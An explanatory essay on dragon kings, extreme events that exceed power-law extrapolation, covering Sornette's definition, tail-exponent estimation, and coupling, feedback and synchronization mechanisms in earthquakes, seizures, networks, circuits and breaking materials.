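# Dragon Kings: Extreme Events That Exceed Power-Law Extrapolation

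## What is a dragon king, and how does it differ from an ordinary extreme event?

A dragon king is an extreme event that is larger than one would expect from the record of smaller events, and that owes its size to an amplifying mechanism the smaller events lacked. Didier Sornette, a physicist then at ETH Zurich, introduced the term in 2009. His examples included stock-market crashes, the rupture of materials under stress, epileptic seizures and the population of Paris. The idea matters to anyone who estimates the odds of a catastrophe from a list of lesser accidents. Such estimates extrapolate from the smaller events, usually along a curve called a power law, and a dragon king by definition exceeds that extrapolation.

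### Power-law tails

Some quantities have a typical size and others don't. Newman (2005), in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, compares people with towns: the tallest man on record was 4.8 times the height of the shortest, while the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. An average is of little use for towns. What helps is the survival function, the share of events larger than a given size $x$. In a power-law (or Pareto) tail it has the form

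$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{u}\right)^{-\alpha}, \qquad x \ge u.$$

Here $u$ is the threshold size above which the law holds, and $\alpha$ is the tail exponent, which sets how quickly large events become rare. If $\alpha = 1$, one in ten of the events above $u$ is bigger than $10u$, and one in a hundred is bigger than $100u$. If $\alpha = 2$, those shares drop to one in a hundred and one in ten thousand. So a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, which is why plots in this field almost always have logarithmic axes.

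(A caution for anyone who goes to the sources: Sornette writes $\mu$ for this exponent, while Newman uses $\alpha$ for the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one. All exponents below are on the scale of the formula above.)

Exponents in real data vary considerably. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, collects values of about 3 for daily moves of the Dow Jones index, 2/3 for the seismic moments of Californian earthquakes (seismic moment is roughly proportional to energy) and 0.4 for the intensity of wars. The variance is infinite when $\alpha$ is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite when $\alpha$ is 1 or less. When the mean is infinite, the average of the observed events never settles, because occasional record-breaking events keep pulling it upward.

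To estimate $\alpha$ from data, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, recommend maximum likelihood, which means choosing the exponent under which the observed events would have been most probable. For $n$ events above the threshold, with sizes $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the answer is

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln (x_i/u)}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\hat{\alpha}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

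The logarithm of a power-law variable has an exponential distribution, so $\ln(x/u)$ averages $1/\alpha$, and the estimator is the reciprocal of the observed average.

Researchers used to estimate a power law's exponent by fitting a least-squares line to a histogram on logarithmic axes. Newman tested this method on a million random numbers generated with a true exponent of 1.5. The fitted line gave 1.26 ± 0.02, while maximum likelihood gave 1.500 ± 0.002. An error of 0.24 changes the expected number of events a thousand times the threshold size by a factor of about five, so the fitted line is a poor baseline for judging whether the largest events exceed the power law.

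The maximum likelihood formula takes the threshold $u$ as given. If $u$ is too low, events that don't follow the power law distort the estimated exponent, and if it is too high, hardly any events remain. Clauset and colleagues stress that the formula also returns a best-fitting exponent even when the data do not follow a power law. A small standard error can still leave large uncertainty about the far tail. With 100 events and an estimated exponent of 1, the standard error is 0.1. One event in 500 exceeds a thousand times the threshold if $\alpha = 0.9$, compared with one in 2,000 if $\alpha = 1.1$.

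### How large an ordinary maximum can be

The largest event in a power-law sample varies more than most people would expect from things like height. Suppose that 100 independent events follow a power law with $u = 1$. The largest is below $x$ only if all 100 are, which happens with probability $(1 - x^{-\alpha})^{100}$. Setting this to one half gives the median size of the largest event, which is about 145 for $\alpha = 1$. The chance that the largest exceeds 1,000 is then $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%, so roughly one sample in ten has a maximum at least about seven times the median by chance alone. For $\alpha = 2$, the median maximum is only 12, and about 0.01% of samples contain an event above 1,000.

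Whether a largest event of a given size is surprising therefore depends on the exponent. At $\alpha = 0.55$, which lies between Sornette's figures for wars and for earthquakes, a largest event of 1,000 would be fairly small.

An analyst might reply that the size of the largest event is the wrong thing to look at, and that the gap between it and the runner-up is more telling. That gap has a simple distribution too. Call the second-largest event $y$. The largest is then an ordinary draw from the part of the tail that lies above $y$, and the chance that such a draw exceeds $r$ times $y$ is

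$$\frac{P(X > ry)}{P(X > y)} = \frac{(ry/u)^{-\alpha}}{(y/u)^{-\alpha}} = r^{-\alpha}.$$

The threshold and $y$ both cancel. The result does not depend on the number of events, so a longer record does not make large gaps rarer. A gap of at least tenfold has a 10% chance at $\alpha = 1$ and a 28% chance at $\alpha = 0.55$. Setting $r^{-\alpha}$ to one half gives a median ratio of $2^{1/\alpha}$, and the textbook *Theory of Financial Risk* gives the same expression for the typical ratio of the largest value to the second largest.

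| Tail exponent α | Median largest of 100 events (u = 1) | Chance that the largest exceeds 1,000 | Median ratio of largest to second largest | Chance of a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | about 8,500 | 90% | 3.5 | 28% |
| 1 | about 145 | 9.5% | 2 | 10% |
| 2 | about 12 | 0.01% | 1.4 | 1% |

With Sornette's own exponents, the formula gives a tenfold gap between the largest and second-largest events a chance of about 40% for wars, 22% for earthquakes (in seismic moment) and 0.1% for daily stock-market moves. Seismologists have long warned that the largest event in a power-law sample can be ten or more times the second largest by luck alone, and Li, Sornette and colleagues (2024) report the warning with approval in their review, *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes*. They also pass on a concern about selection. Someone who searches 20 unrelated records with $\alpha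 = 1$ for a dragon king should expect to find two tenfold gaps, and has an 88% chance of finding at least one.

### Two conditions: size and origin

A big gap proves little, so Sornette's definition requires more than size. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, define dragon kings as extreme events that belong to a different population from the rest "in a precise quantitative and mechanistic sense". Li and colleagues explain that "king" refers to exceptional size and "dragon" to unusual origin. A dragon king must lie beyond the tail fitted to the smaller events, and it must have been produced by something that was weak or absent in them.

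An event can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. Under the gap formula, one sample in ten at $\alpha = 1$ has a largest member far larger than the others, even though the same process produced them all. A badly chosen threshold or a poor fit can also make an ordinary event look like a dragon king by putting the fitted line in the wrong place.

Conversely, an extreme event can have a special origin without being visibly too large for its distribution. Sornette raises this case himself, although it counts against his most convenient test. His example comes from simplified simulations of turbulence, which replace the fluid with a series of nested shells. Some of the extreme velocities in these simulations belong to intense pulses that travel across several shells and keep their shape, while the ordinary fluctuations around them are incoherent. The distribution for a single shell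 may have no break or bump that reveals the pulses. One can detect them by rescaling the distributions from different shells and overlaying them, because the curves then agree for small velocities but differ for large ones. Sornette makes a similar claim about stock-market crashes, which he finds in the record of unbroken runs of losses but not in the record of single days.

The choice of what to measure can therefore create or hide a dragon king. Sornette says "there is no unique methodology" and recommends using several tools. This is scientifically reasonable, but it also gives an analyst who believes in dragon kings more chances to find one. An analyst who tries daily losses, then runs of losses, then runs that allow small rebounds has made three attempts, which raises the same selection problem as the 20 records.

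A statistical test can provide evidence only about an event's size. Evidence about its origin has to come from other sources, such as experiments that switch the mechanism on and off, or physical traces that the extreme events have and the small ones lack. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), a review that discusses the idea alongside the standard explanations of power laws, notes that dragon kings are hard to tell from regular large events because they are rare and the extra mechanism may be inactive for most of the system's history.

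The definition is also somewhat loose about which origins count. Li and colleagues say that Sornette coined the term to stress events that grow from within a system, as opposed to outliers that come from outside. But their own list of mechanisms begins with external shocks, illustrated by the meteorite that struck 66 million years ago and is associated with the extinction of the dinosaurs. Pisarenko and Sornette also allow for "strong external forces" in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions* (2011). The difference matters because much of the appeal of dragon kings is the hope of predicting them. A crisis that develops inside a system might leave signs there beforehand, whereas studying Cretaceous ecology would not have revealed the coming meteorite.

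### From "king" to "outlier" to "dragon king"

The vocabulary took about a decade to settle. In 1998 Jean Laherrère, who worked on oil reserves, and Sornette described a "king" effect. Laherrère and Sornette, in *Stretched exponential distributions in Nature and Economy*, fitted a curve to the sizes of French towns and noticed that Paris sat far above it. Their gloss was that a new king kills the barons to avoid competition. China and India were kings too, among the populations of countries. The curve in that paper was not a power law; it was a stretched exponential, which bends downward on logarithmic axes and so has a thinner tail. It is easier to stand out above a thin tail than above a heavy one, and a king in the 1998 sense is therefore not automatically a dragon king in the later sense. (Sornette argued in 2009 that for French towns the fitted curve is so close to a power law that the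 difference hardly matters.)

In the same year, and again in 2001, Anders Johansen and Sornette wrote about the largest falls in stock markets and called them "outliers". Sornette later stopped using the word. In ordinary statistics, an outlier is a bad data point, caused by a misread instrument or an extra zero, that the analyst discards to keep it from distorting the results. The word is a poor fit for a market crash, which is a real event and may be the most important one in the data.

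The 2009 paper reused the word "king" with a different explanation. The wealth of a country's subjects tends to follow a power law, but the monarch's fortune lies beyond it, as Sornette illustrates with the rulers of Thailand, Brunei, Morocco and several other states. The monarch got rich in a different way from the richest merchant. "Dragon" emphasized this difference in kind, since a dragon is not just a large ordinary animal. Calling Paris a dragon king therefore asserts a cause for its position on a graph, in this case centuries of centralized French government, while the earlier term "outlier" described only the position.

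### Earthquakes that did not stop, and black swans

Sornette was arguing against a view of catastrophes that he summarizes by saying that a great earthquake is "an earthquake that started small ... and did not stop". A power law has no characteristic scale, since the fraction of events above $x$ that also exceed $10x$ is the same whatever $x$ is. That suggests that one mechanism produces events of every size. If so, an event that will become huge looks at first like any of the countless small ones, and nobody can pick it out in advance. The physicist Per Bak held this view, which goes together with self-organized criticality, the theory that some systems drive themselves into a state where a single process produces events of all sizes.

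Each step in that reasoning is weaker than it seems, even without evidence of dragon kings. Newman reports the conventional wisdom that many different mechanisms produce power laws, so a straight line on logarithmic axes does not show that a single mechanism produced it. A shared size distribution also does not rule out forecasting, because it pools events from quiet and dangerous periods and does not show whether an observer could have told those periods apart.

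Li and colleagues describe a more direct challenge from computer simulations of sliding faults. In these simulations, one class of ruptures stops on its own soon after it begins, at magnitudes up to about 6 or 6.5, while another class continues until it meets a strong barrier. If real faults work this way, some small earthquakes stop for reasons that never applied to great ones. But the simulated faults are homogeneous, unlike real ones. Also, a runaway rupture that hit a barrier early would end as an earthquake of ordinary size, with the distinct origin of a dragon king but not its extreme size.

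The dragon-king concept was also aimed at Nassim Taleb's black swan. Taleb, a writer and former trader, uses the term for a high-impact event that observers did not expect and explain only afterwards. Sornette's papers tend to treat black swans as the extreme members of a power-law population. In *Prediction*, Sornette and Osorio (2010) call the dragon-king concept a "frontal refutal" of the claim that black swans characterize most systems. In *Black swans or dragon kings?*, Janczura and Weron (2011) likewise set up their statistical test with black swans as the events that a power law accounts for and dragon kings as those it does not.

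This contrast is convenient but somewhat unfair. Taleb defines a black swan by what observers knew, while Sornette defines a dragon king by how the event came about, so an event can be both. A crash that nobody expected, produced by a feedback loop that nobody had noticed, is both. If a regulator had been watching the loop for a year, the crash would be only a dragon king. Taleb has said that a power-law model turns black swans grey, because its users already assign large events a fair probability. Yukalov and Sornette are more careful in *Statistical Outliers and Dragon-Kings as Bose-Condensed Droplets* (2012), where they describe a power-law tail event as only "one possible incarnation" of a black swan.

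The two schools do differ on prediction. Taleb advises people to prepare and not to rely on forecasts. Sornette's gloomy conclusion is that extremes are more frequent than the fitted tail implies. His hopeful one is that, because a special process produces them, someone who understands the process may be able to diagnose a system on its way to a crisis. The statistical excess is enough to support the first conclusion, but the second also requires the special process to exist and to leave detectable traces before the event, which the definition does not guarantee.

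### Does unpredictability excuse anyone?

Sornette and Ouillon also object on moral grounds to the belief that catastrophes are unpredictable. They call it "dangerous" because no one can be held responsible for disasters in human-controlled activities if those disasters are pure surprises. They argue that people can be held accountable for dragon kings, provided that these can be diagnosed in advance. The argument has some merit, because a manager can't excuse an accident by saying "Nobody could have seen it coming" if there were warning signs.

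The argument gives no reason to accept the hypothesis, though, because the benefits of being able to predict catastrophes are not evidence that we can. It also depends on confusing not knowing when an event will happen with not knowing how often such events happen. Nobody can name the date of a river's next great flood, but the record of past floods gives a rate, and an engineer who ignores that rate when building a levee is negligent by any standard. In the example with $\alpha = 1$, a planner who expects another 100 events faces a 9.5% chance of at least one above 1,000, which is a large enough risk to make the planner responsible for preparing for it. Taleb's advice to limit one's exposure also gives people a duty, arguably a stricter one, because it applies whether or not there is a warning.

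Where no one can yet diagnose a dragon king, a careless operator can excuse a disaster by blaming a special mechanism missing from the model, just as easily as by calling it a black swan. An operator who trusts the warning system also has less reason to pay for the higher wall.

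## How can coupling between parts produce system-wide events?

One candidate for the amplifying mechanism is coupling, or how strongly the state of one part of a system affects the others. If a part fails and its load shifts to its neighbours, they may fail too. Simple models of this process can produce small isolated failures, failures of every size that follow a power law, or failures of the entire system that lie well above the power law. The outcome depends on how strong the coupling is and how much the parts differ. Later work showed that it also depends on how the system takes on load and how its operators repair it.

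### Sandpiles and the critical point

The sandpile model, which Per Bak and two colleagues introduced in 1987, is the standard case of a single mechanism that yields a power law. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* gives the rules. Each site on a square grid holds some grains of sand, and the simulation repeats these steps:

1. Drop one grain on a randomly chosen site.
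2. If the site now holds four grains, it topples. It loses four grains, and each of its four neighbours gains one.
3. Any neighbour that reaches four topples as well, and so on, until every site holds three or fewer.
4. Only then drop the next grain.

Toppling moves sand without destroying it, but grains that fall over the edge of the grid leave the system. The size of an avalanche is the number of topplings that one added grain sets off.

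Many grains set off nothing, while a few set off avalanches across much of the grid. Whether avalanche sizes follow a power law depends on how many further topplings each toppling causes on average. If the number is below one, a chain of topplings soon dies out. If it is above one, a chain can grow until the size of the grid limits it. At exactly one, chains of every length occur, and in the simplest calculation, which ignores the geometry of the grid, their sizes follow a power law with $\alpha = 1/2$.

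The rules push the pile towards this balance. On a sparse pile, avalanches stop before they reach the edge, so sand accumulates and the average rises. On an overloaded pile, large avalanches carry sand over the edge and the average falls. This happens without outside tuning, which is why it is called self-organized criticality.

The balance point is a phase transition, a change in the collective behaviour of many interacting parts that occurs when some quantity, here the amount of sand per site, passes a critical value. Below that value every disturbance dies out, and above it activity can sustain itself. The sandpile's transition is second-order, meaning that the level of sustained activity grows gradually from zero, much as magnetism returns to a piece of iron as it cools. In a first-order transition the level jumps, as when water boils.

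The sandpile fits Bak's view of a catastrophe as a small event that did not stop. (The power law is only approximate even here. Large avalanches on the square grid fit an exponent of about 0.31, and small ones fit about 0.15.)

### Blocks and springs

In the slider-block model, which goes back to Burridge and Knopoff in 1967, a row of blocks sits on a rough surface. A spring joins each block to a plate that moves slowly forward, and other springs join neighbouring blocks. The coupling is the stiffness of the springs between blocks relative to that of the plate springs, and it can be adjusted. As the plate moves, it stretches its springs until the pull on some block exceeds static friction and the block slips. Friction is lower on a moving block, so it slides some way before it sticks again. The slip relaxes the block's own plate spring but increases the pull on its neighbours, so they may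 slip too.

When the springs connecting the blocks are weak, one block's slip barely changes the pull on the next, so the blocks fail one or a few at a time. Stiffer springs pass on more of the load, so a slip can spread to neighbours near their own limits, causing cascades of many sizes. When the springs are very stiff, the row moves almost like a solid bar. Sornette and Ouillon cite simulations by Sachs and colleagues in which these system-wide slips lay clearly above the power law for smaller ones. They attribute the excess to synchronization. A system-wide slip unloads all the blocks at once, so they reload together and approach their limits at about the same time.

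*Critical behavior of slider-block model* (2009) describes a more complicated progression. Small events at first resemble a power law, while larger ones are less frequent than the power law predicts. As the stiffness rises, an extra peak appears at about half the length of the row. The distribution approaches a power law plus a separate spike of system-wide events only when the springs are stiffer still. A stiffness of 1,000 was enough for rows of 25, 50 and 100 blocks, but rows of 500 and 1,000 blocks still had the half-length peak. Even so, system-wide slips dominated a row of 500 blocks at this stiffness in *Recurrent frequency-size distribution of characteristic events* (2008).

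So the same springs can count as very stiff in a short row but only moderately stiff in a long one. *Critical behavior of slider-block model* therefore warns that the first system-wide events in a finite model do not mark a critical point of the infinite one. If an entire small network fails, we can't infer that it has crossed a phase transition, or that a larger network with the same coupling would fail as a whole.

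### Coupling against heterogeneity

Sornette and colleagues drew a general diagram of these regimes in 1994, and Osorio and colleagues applied it to the brain in 2010. Its axes are coupling and heterogeneity, or how much the parts differ. It is meant for threshold oscillators, which load slowly, discharge suddenly at a limit, and then load again. In the version that Sornette and Osorio describe, the parts discharge incoherently when coupling is very weak and heterogeneity is large. Slightly stronger coupling produces the power law. Even stronger coupling, or less heterogeneity, leads to the synchronized regime where dragon kings belong, with large events of a characteristic size at fairly regular intervals.

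Heterogeneity opposes synchronization because a spreading cascade keeps reaching parts that are far from their limits, which can stop it. In a row of identical, equally loaded blocks, all the blocks approach their limits together, so when one fails, none of the others is far enough from its limit to stop the cascade.

The diagram shows the order of the regimes but not where a real system falls among them. Its axes have no units, and their meaning depends on the application. For the blocks, heterogeneity is variation in friction, whereas Sornette and Osorio equate it with the amplitude of random noise. Assigning a power grid to the synchronized region because it once had an enormous blackout does not explain the blackout. To use the diagram as an explanation, an analyst has to measure the grid's coupling independently of the blackout.

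Stronger coupling does not always make extreme events more common. *Extreme events at the onset of epileptic-like intermittent activity of FitzHugh-Nagumo oscillators* (2024) simulated 50 neuron-like oscillators on a network and counted moments of unusually high synchronization. As the coupling increased, the share of such moments went up and down, with a second peak near the point where full synchronization became stable. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation of some dragon kings as bursts in which a system almost reaches global synchronization but fails to stay there. Such bursts would not stand out if all the parts always moved together.

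### The seizure experiment

A drug can effectively strengthen the coupling between neurons in a brain, whereas researchers have no way to strengthen the coupling between geological faults. In *Epileptic Seizures*, Osorio, Frei and colleagues (2007) analyzed 16,032 seizures that an algorithm had detected in brain recordings from 60 patients with drug-resistant epilepsy. They defined a seizure's energy as its peak intensity times its duration. The energies roughly followed a power law with the same exponent as Californian earthquakes, about 2/3. The team, which included Sornette, reasoned that if both systems are networks of threshold oscillators, stronger coupling between neurons should add seizures with a characteristic size and rhythm.

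They tested this prediction on 19 rats, using the highest concentration of a convulsant called 3-MPA that the animals could survive. The power law in seizure energies was still visible, but with a "shoulder", an excess of seizures around one high energy. The distribution of intervals between seizures also had a peak at about 13 seconds. Sornette later described a comparison group of nine rats on relatively low doses, whose seizure energies followed a power law.

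This is better evidence than there is for most claims about dragon kings. The researchers made their prediction first, then changed the supposed cause themselves instead of looking for one after the event. The comparison group matters a good deal. The 2007 preprint compared drugged rats only with human patients, and it used different detection rules for the two. A human seizure had to reach a threshold of 22 and stay there for 0.84 seconds, while a rat seizure only had to reach 10, with no minimum duration.

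The experiment still has gaps. The dose was a stand-in for coupling, which nobody measured, and a convulsant might lengthen seizures in ways that have little to do with synchronization. Two dose levels can't show where one regime gives way to the other. Nobody varied heterogeneity at all. Osorio and colleagues also pointed out the shoulder on a graph without testing formally whether chance could explain it. (*Are Epileptic Seizures Quakes of the Brain?* (2011) reports a similar shoulder among the individual electrical pulses within one rat seizure.)

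Sornette and Ouillon summarize papers by Plenz and de Arcangelis on bursts of firing in cortical tissue, which cover more of the diagram. When excitation and inhibition were balanced, burst sizes followed a power law. Slightly reducing excitation made large bursts rarer than under a power law, while slightly reducing inhibition produced two populations, ordinary bursts and bursts that spanned the system. These results support the idea that coupling controls the regime in neurons, but a slice of cortex in a dish is very different from a financial market.

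### Networks that wear out and get repaired

In all of these cases, someone sets the coupling from outside. Lin, Burghardt and colleagues (2017) asked in *Self-Organization of Dragon Kings* whether a network could produce dragon kings by itself, through ordinary wear and repair. Each node in their model has three neighbours and is either weak or strong. At each step, the simulation picks a node at random. If the node is strong, it becomes weak and nothing else happens. If it is weak, it fails, and the failure spreads to any weak node with a failed neighbour. When the cascade stops, all failed nodes return to service, and each weak node that failed has a small chance of becoming strong.

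The model has two versions that differ in one rule. In the "inoculation" version, strong nodes never fail, so a failure stays within one cluster of connected weak nodes. In the "complex contagion" version, a strong node fails once two of its neighbours have failed. Lin and colleagues simulated networks of a million nodes. With little reinforcement, cascade sizes in both versions followed a power law that eventually tapered off, but the complex contagion version also produced a separate group of cascades in which over 99.9% of the nodes failed.

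These cascades meet both conditions for a dragon king. They are far too large for the tail, and they depend on a process, the collapse of strong nodes, that a failure confined to one weak cluster lacks. The process starts when a strong node has two links into the same failed cluster, and the chance of this works like the birthday problem. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. In the same way, the number of pairs of links leaving a failed cluster grows with the square of their number. If a cluster has $L$ outgoing links, the chance that it brings down at least one strong node is about

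$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{L(L-1)}{2N_{\text{eff}}}\right),$$

where $N_{\text{eff}}$ plays the part of the number of days in the year and is proportional to the size of the network. The strong node then passes the failure to another weak cluster, which adds its own links, and so on.

Bringing down one strong node is not enough to collapse the whole network, so Lin and colleagues used simulations to find how large the first cluster of failed nodes must be for a total collapse to have a 50% chance. This critical size grew as the number of nodes to the power 0.59. In a network 100 times larger, the critical cluster is only about 15 times larger, so it makes up a smaller fraction of the network.

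The size of the first cluster to fail predicted with high accuracy whether a total collapse would follow. The overall share of weak nodes was usually a poor predictor, and past collapses were almost no help in predicting when the next would occur. An operator who knew which nodes were weak could therefore identify the dangerous clusters in advance, but could not predict when one would fail.

Lin and colleagues also tried to prevent collapses without increasing the total amount of reinforcement. They sampled a few weak nodes, found the cluster each belonged to, and strengthened a node in the largest of these clusters. Sampling several nodes made collapses rarer by orders of magnitude, but sampling only one made them more frequent than using no strategy at all. This is probably because ordinary repair already favours big clusters. A big cluster is more likely to contain the first node to fail,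 and all of its nodes then get a chance of reinforcement, so its share of the repairs grows with the square of its size. When a single node is sampled at random, the share grows only in proportion to size.

In this model, every node has the same number of neighbours, and all strong nodes have the same breaking point. Lin and colleagues say they have not yet explored what happens when these vary, so it is unclear how their result fits the diagram of coupling and heterogeneity.

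### Dragon kings in the sandpile itself

Sornette's diagram puts self-organized criticality and dragon kings in separate regions. Mikaberidze, Plaud and D'Souza (2023) showed in *Dragon kings in self-organized criticality systems* that the two can occur in the same model. Whether they do depends on the size of each addition of load, called the driving impulse $\Delta E$, relative to the dissipation $\varepsilon$, the amount of load that leaves the system per unit of activity.

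One of their examples is an infection on a network. Each infected node passes the infection to each neighbour with probability $E$ and then recovers. Before every outbreak $E$ rises by $\Delta E$, and during the outbreak it falls by $\varepsilon$ for each infected node at each time step. There is a critical value $E_c$ above which an outbreak can sustain itself. But outbreaks above $E_c$ can still fizzle out by luck, and when dissipation is very weak these small outbreaks hardly lower $E$. The system can therefore climb well past the critical point while it still looks quiet. When a large outbreak finally starts, it runs until it has used up the surplus, so its size is

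$$S = \frac{E - E_c}{\varepsilon}.$$

Close to the critical point, the chance that an outbreak takes off is proportional to the surplus $E - E_c$. The typical surplus at take-off then grows as the square root of $\Delta E$, which gives a typical dragon-king size proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta E}/\varepsilon$. The ordinary power law has its own upper limit, proportional to $(\Delta E/\varepsilon)^2$, and only the smaller of these two sizes matters. A dragon-king peak appears when the first is much smaller than the second, which happens when

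$$\Delta E \gg \varepsilon^{2/3}.$$

If dissipation falls by a factor of 1,000, load increments must shrink by a factor of about 100 to keep the system equally safe. Large increments let a surplus build up, and strong dissipation lets small cascades drain it.

Simulations on networks of 5,000 nodes supported the exponent of 2/3 for both the infection model and a sandpile. However, Mikaberidze and colleagues had to fit the constant in front of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, which sets the position of the boundary. It was 4 for the infection model but 0.013 for the sandpile on the same type of network. That difference, a factor of about 300, leaves too much uncertainty to tell whether a particular system is safe, though the direction of the advice (smaller increments, more dissipation) doesn't depend on the constant.

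The result also makes the definition of a dragon king harder to apply. The giant outbreak spreads by the same local rule as every small one and differs in the surplus present when it began. If a hidden surplus counts as a distinct mechanism, an event's special origin can lie in the state of the system beforehand. That would help forecasters, because they might be able to measure the surplus.

### Two circuits that fall out of step

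In *Predictability and suppression of extreme events in a chaotic system*, Cavalcante, Oriá, Sornette and colleagues (2013) explained, forecast and prevented dragon kings in a laboratory experiment. They built two nearly identical electronic circuits whose voltages fluctuate chaotically, and coupled them in one direction, so that a "master" circuit drove a "slave". The slave followed the master closely most of the time, but occasionally the two diverged in a brief burst before synchronising again. The team recorded nearly a million bursts and defined the size of each as the largest separation between the circuits during it.

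Synchronization broke down because the coupling corrects differences between the circuits only on average. In some states, small differences grow. The worst is the state in which both voltages and the current are zero, a balance point like a pencil standing on its tip, from which each circuit swings off to one side or the other. Even with components matched to better than 1%, the circuits differ slightly, and near the balance point this difference grows exponentially. The largest bursts came after the master had moved very close to the balance point and stayed there for a long time.

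The same picture accounts for the distribution of sizes. Let $a$ be the initial distance of the pair's midpoint from the balance point, and $b$ half the initial gap between the circuits. Both grow at the same rate until one circuit reaches a limit $m$, where exponential growth stops. If $a$ is larger than $b$, both circuits swing to the same side, and the final separation is

$$B = \frac{2mb}{a + b}.$$

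A large $B$ requires a small $a$. If the midpoint is equally likely to start at any short distance from the balance point, the chance that $B$ exceeds $x$ is roughly proportional to $1/x$, a power law with $\alpha = 1$. The experimental results matched this prediction. If $a$ is smaller than $b$, the circuits swing to opposite sides and end up about $2m$ apart, whatever their starting values. These bursts form a peak at the far end of the distribution, and Cavalcante and colleagues call them dragon kings.

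The dragon-king label is debatable here. Cavalcante and colleagues note that the peak contains about as much probability as the power law would have assigned to all larger bursts had it continued forever. Someone extrapolating from the small bursts would therefore have predicted roughly the right number of very large ones but overestimated the size of the biggest. The peak rises above the power law only because the circuits can't move any further apart. Small and large bursts also share an origin, since the calculation derives both from the same balance point.

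The team could forecast the largest bursts because it knew where the instability was and could watch the circuits approach it. Neither required the bursts to exceed the power law. The team raised an alarm when the size of the master's state, which ranged up to about 4, fell below 0.50 and stayed there. During each alarm, they added a weak correction, about 3% of the system's size, that pulled the slave back towards the master. The correction was active 1.5% of the time, and it eliminated the largest bursts while leaving the small ones unchanged.

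Those advantages are hard to reproduce outside a laboratory. Six numbers fully describe the state of the two circuits, the equations are known, and a million bursts were available for choosing the alarm level. Even so, the level that worked in a computer model of the circuits was 0.32, compared with 0.50 in the real ones, so it still had to be calibrated on the real circuits. A regulator with two or three past crashes has no comparable data for calibration. *Using reservoir computer to predict and prevent extreme events* (2020) used machine learning to suppress the bursts in a model of the circuits, but that model can also supply as much data as needed.

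Cavalcante and colleagues conjecture that the same kind of breakdown causes dragon kings in many large networks, but this remains unproven. *Extreme events in two-coupled chaotic oscillators* (2024) found similar breakdowns in another pair of oscillators but did not determine whether the breakdowns are linked to dragon-king statistics.

A model can show that a mechanism is enough to produce outsized events, but not that it produced a given blackout or crash, because stiff springs, failing strong nodes and a hidden surplus can all put a peak at the end of a distribution. These mechanisms call for different remedies, so an engineer choosing between looser coupling, smaller load increments and targeted reinforcement needs to measure coupling and breaking points in the actual system, whether it is a power grid, a market or a group of interacting AI agents. Sornette acknowledged in 2009 that nobody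 had yet made such measurements for earthquake faults. Choosing the wrong remedy can be worse than doing nothing, as random reinforcement was in Lin and colleagues' network.

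## How does positive feedback produce a runaway event, and does it give warning?

A cascade can cross a strongly coupled network in moments, which leaves little time to react. Positive feedback, in which a quantity grows faster the larger it gets, can take months or years to build to a catastrophe. If the feedback is strong enough, the growth cannot continue past a definite date. Sornette and his colleagues have used this idea to explain how materials break and to forecast when financial bubbles will end. The idea is convincing for materials under test, where an engineer controls the load. The market forecasts are much less convincing, partly because the forecasters did not define success in advance.

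### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

Money in a savings account grows by the same percentage every year. If $x$ is the balance and $k$ the growth rate, then $dx/dt = kx$. The solution, $x_0 e^{kt}$, gets very large eventually but is finite on every date. Now suppose that the percentage growth rate itself rises with size, as $k x^{\delta}$ with $\delta$ above 0. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k\,x^{1+\delta}.$$

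Dividing both sides by $x^{1+\delta}$ and integrating gives $x^{-\delta} = x_0^{-\delta} - \delta k t$, or

$$x(t) = x_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{t_c}\right)^{-1/\delta}, \qquad t_c = \frac{1}{\delta k x_0^{\delta}}.$$

The bracket shrinks to zero at time $t_c$, so $x$ becomes infinite then. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. The table compares the two kinds of growth for $x_0 = 1$, $k = 0.1$ per year and $\delta = 1$.

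| Year | Exponential growth | Growth with δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |

Under exponential growth, the quantity doubles every 6.9 years. With $\delta = 1$, the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the one after that 1.25. The total time approaches 10 years but never exceeds it, so infinitely many doublings occur before year 10.

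The singularity marks a date by which the equation must have stopped applying, because the material breaks or the buyers run out of money before any crack or price becomes infinite. The date is also sensitive to the exponent. With the same $k$, it moves from year 10 to year 20 if $\delta$ is 0.5, and to year 100 if $\delta$ is 0.1. The two curves in the table differ by only about 2% in year 2, so an observer with noisy data might not be able to tell them apart until much of the warning time has passed.

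### Why a material under load breaks suddenly

A cable made of many fibres shows where such an equation could come from. Suppose the cable holds a fixed weight, which its surviving fibres share equally. Let $s$ be the load on each survivor, and suppose that a fibre's chance of snapping per unit of time is $c\,s^{p}$. Every fibre that snaps adds to the load on the others, and the load per fibre grows by the same percentage as the number of fibres shrinks. So

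$$\frac{ds}{dt} = c\,s^{1+p},$$

which is the runaway equation with $\delta = p$. If $p$ were 0, fibres would snap at a rate that ignored the load, and the load on each survivor would only grow exponentially. For $p$ above 0 the cable has a definite failure time, and doubling the weight shortens its life by a factor of $2^p$.

Real composites share load less evenly, but small cracks still make further cracks more likely. Sornette describes experiments in which researchers held composite materials under constant stress and recorded the sound energy that each small crack released. These energies followed a power law. The final break, in which one crack ran through the whole specimen, released many times more energy than the largest earlier event. (He supports this with the loud snap that anyone can hear, and gives no figure for the excess.)

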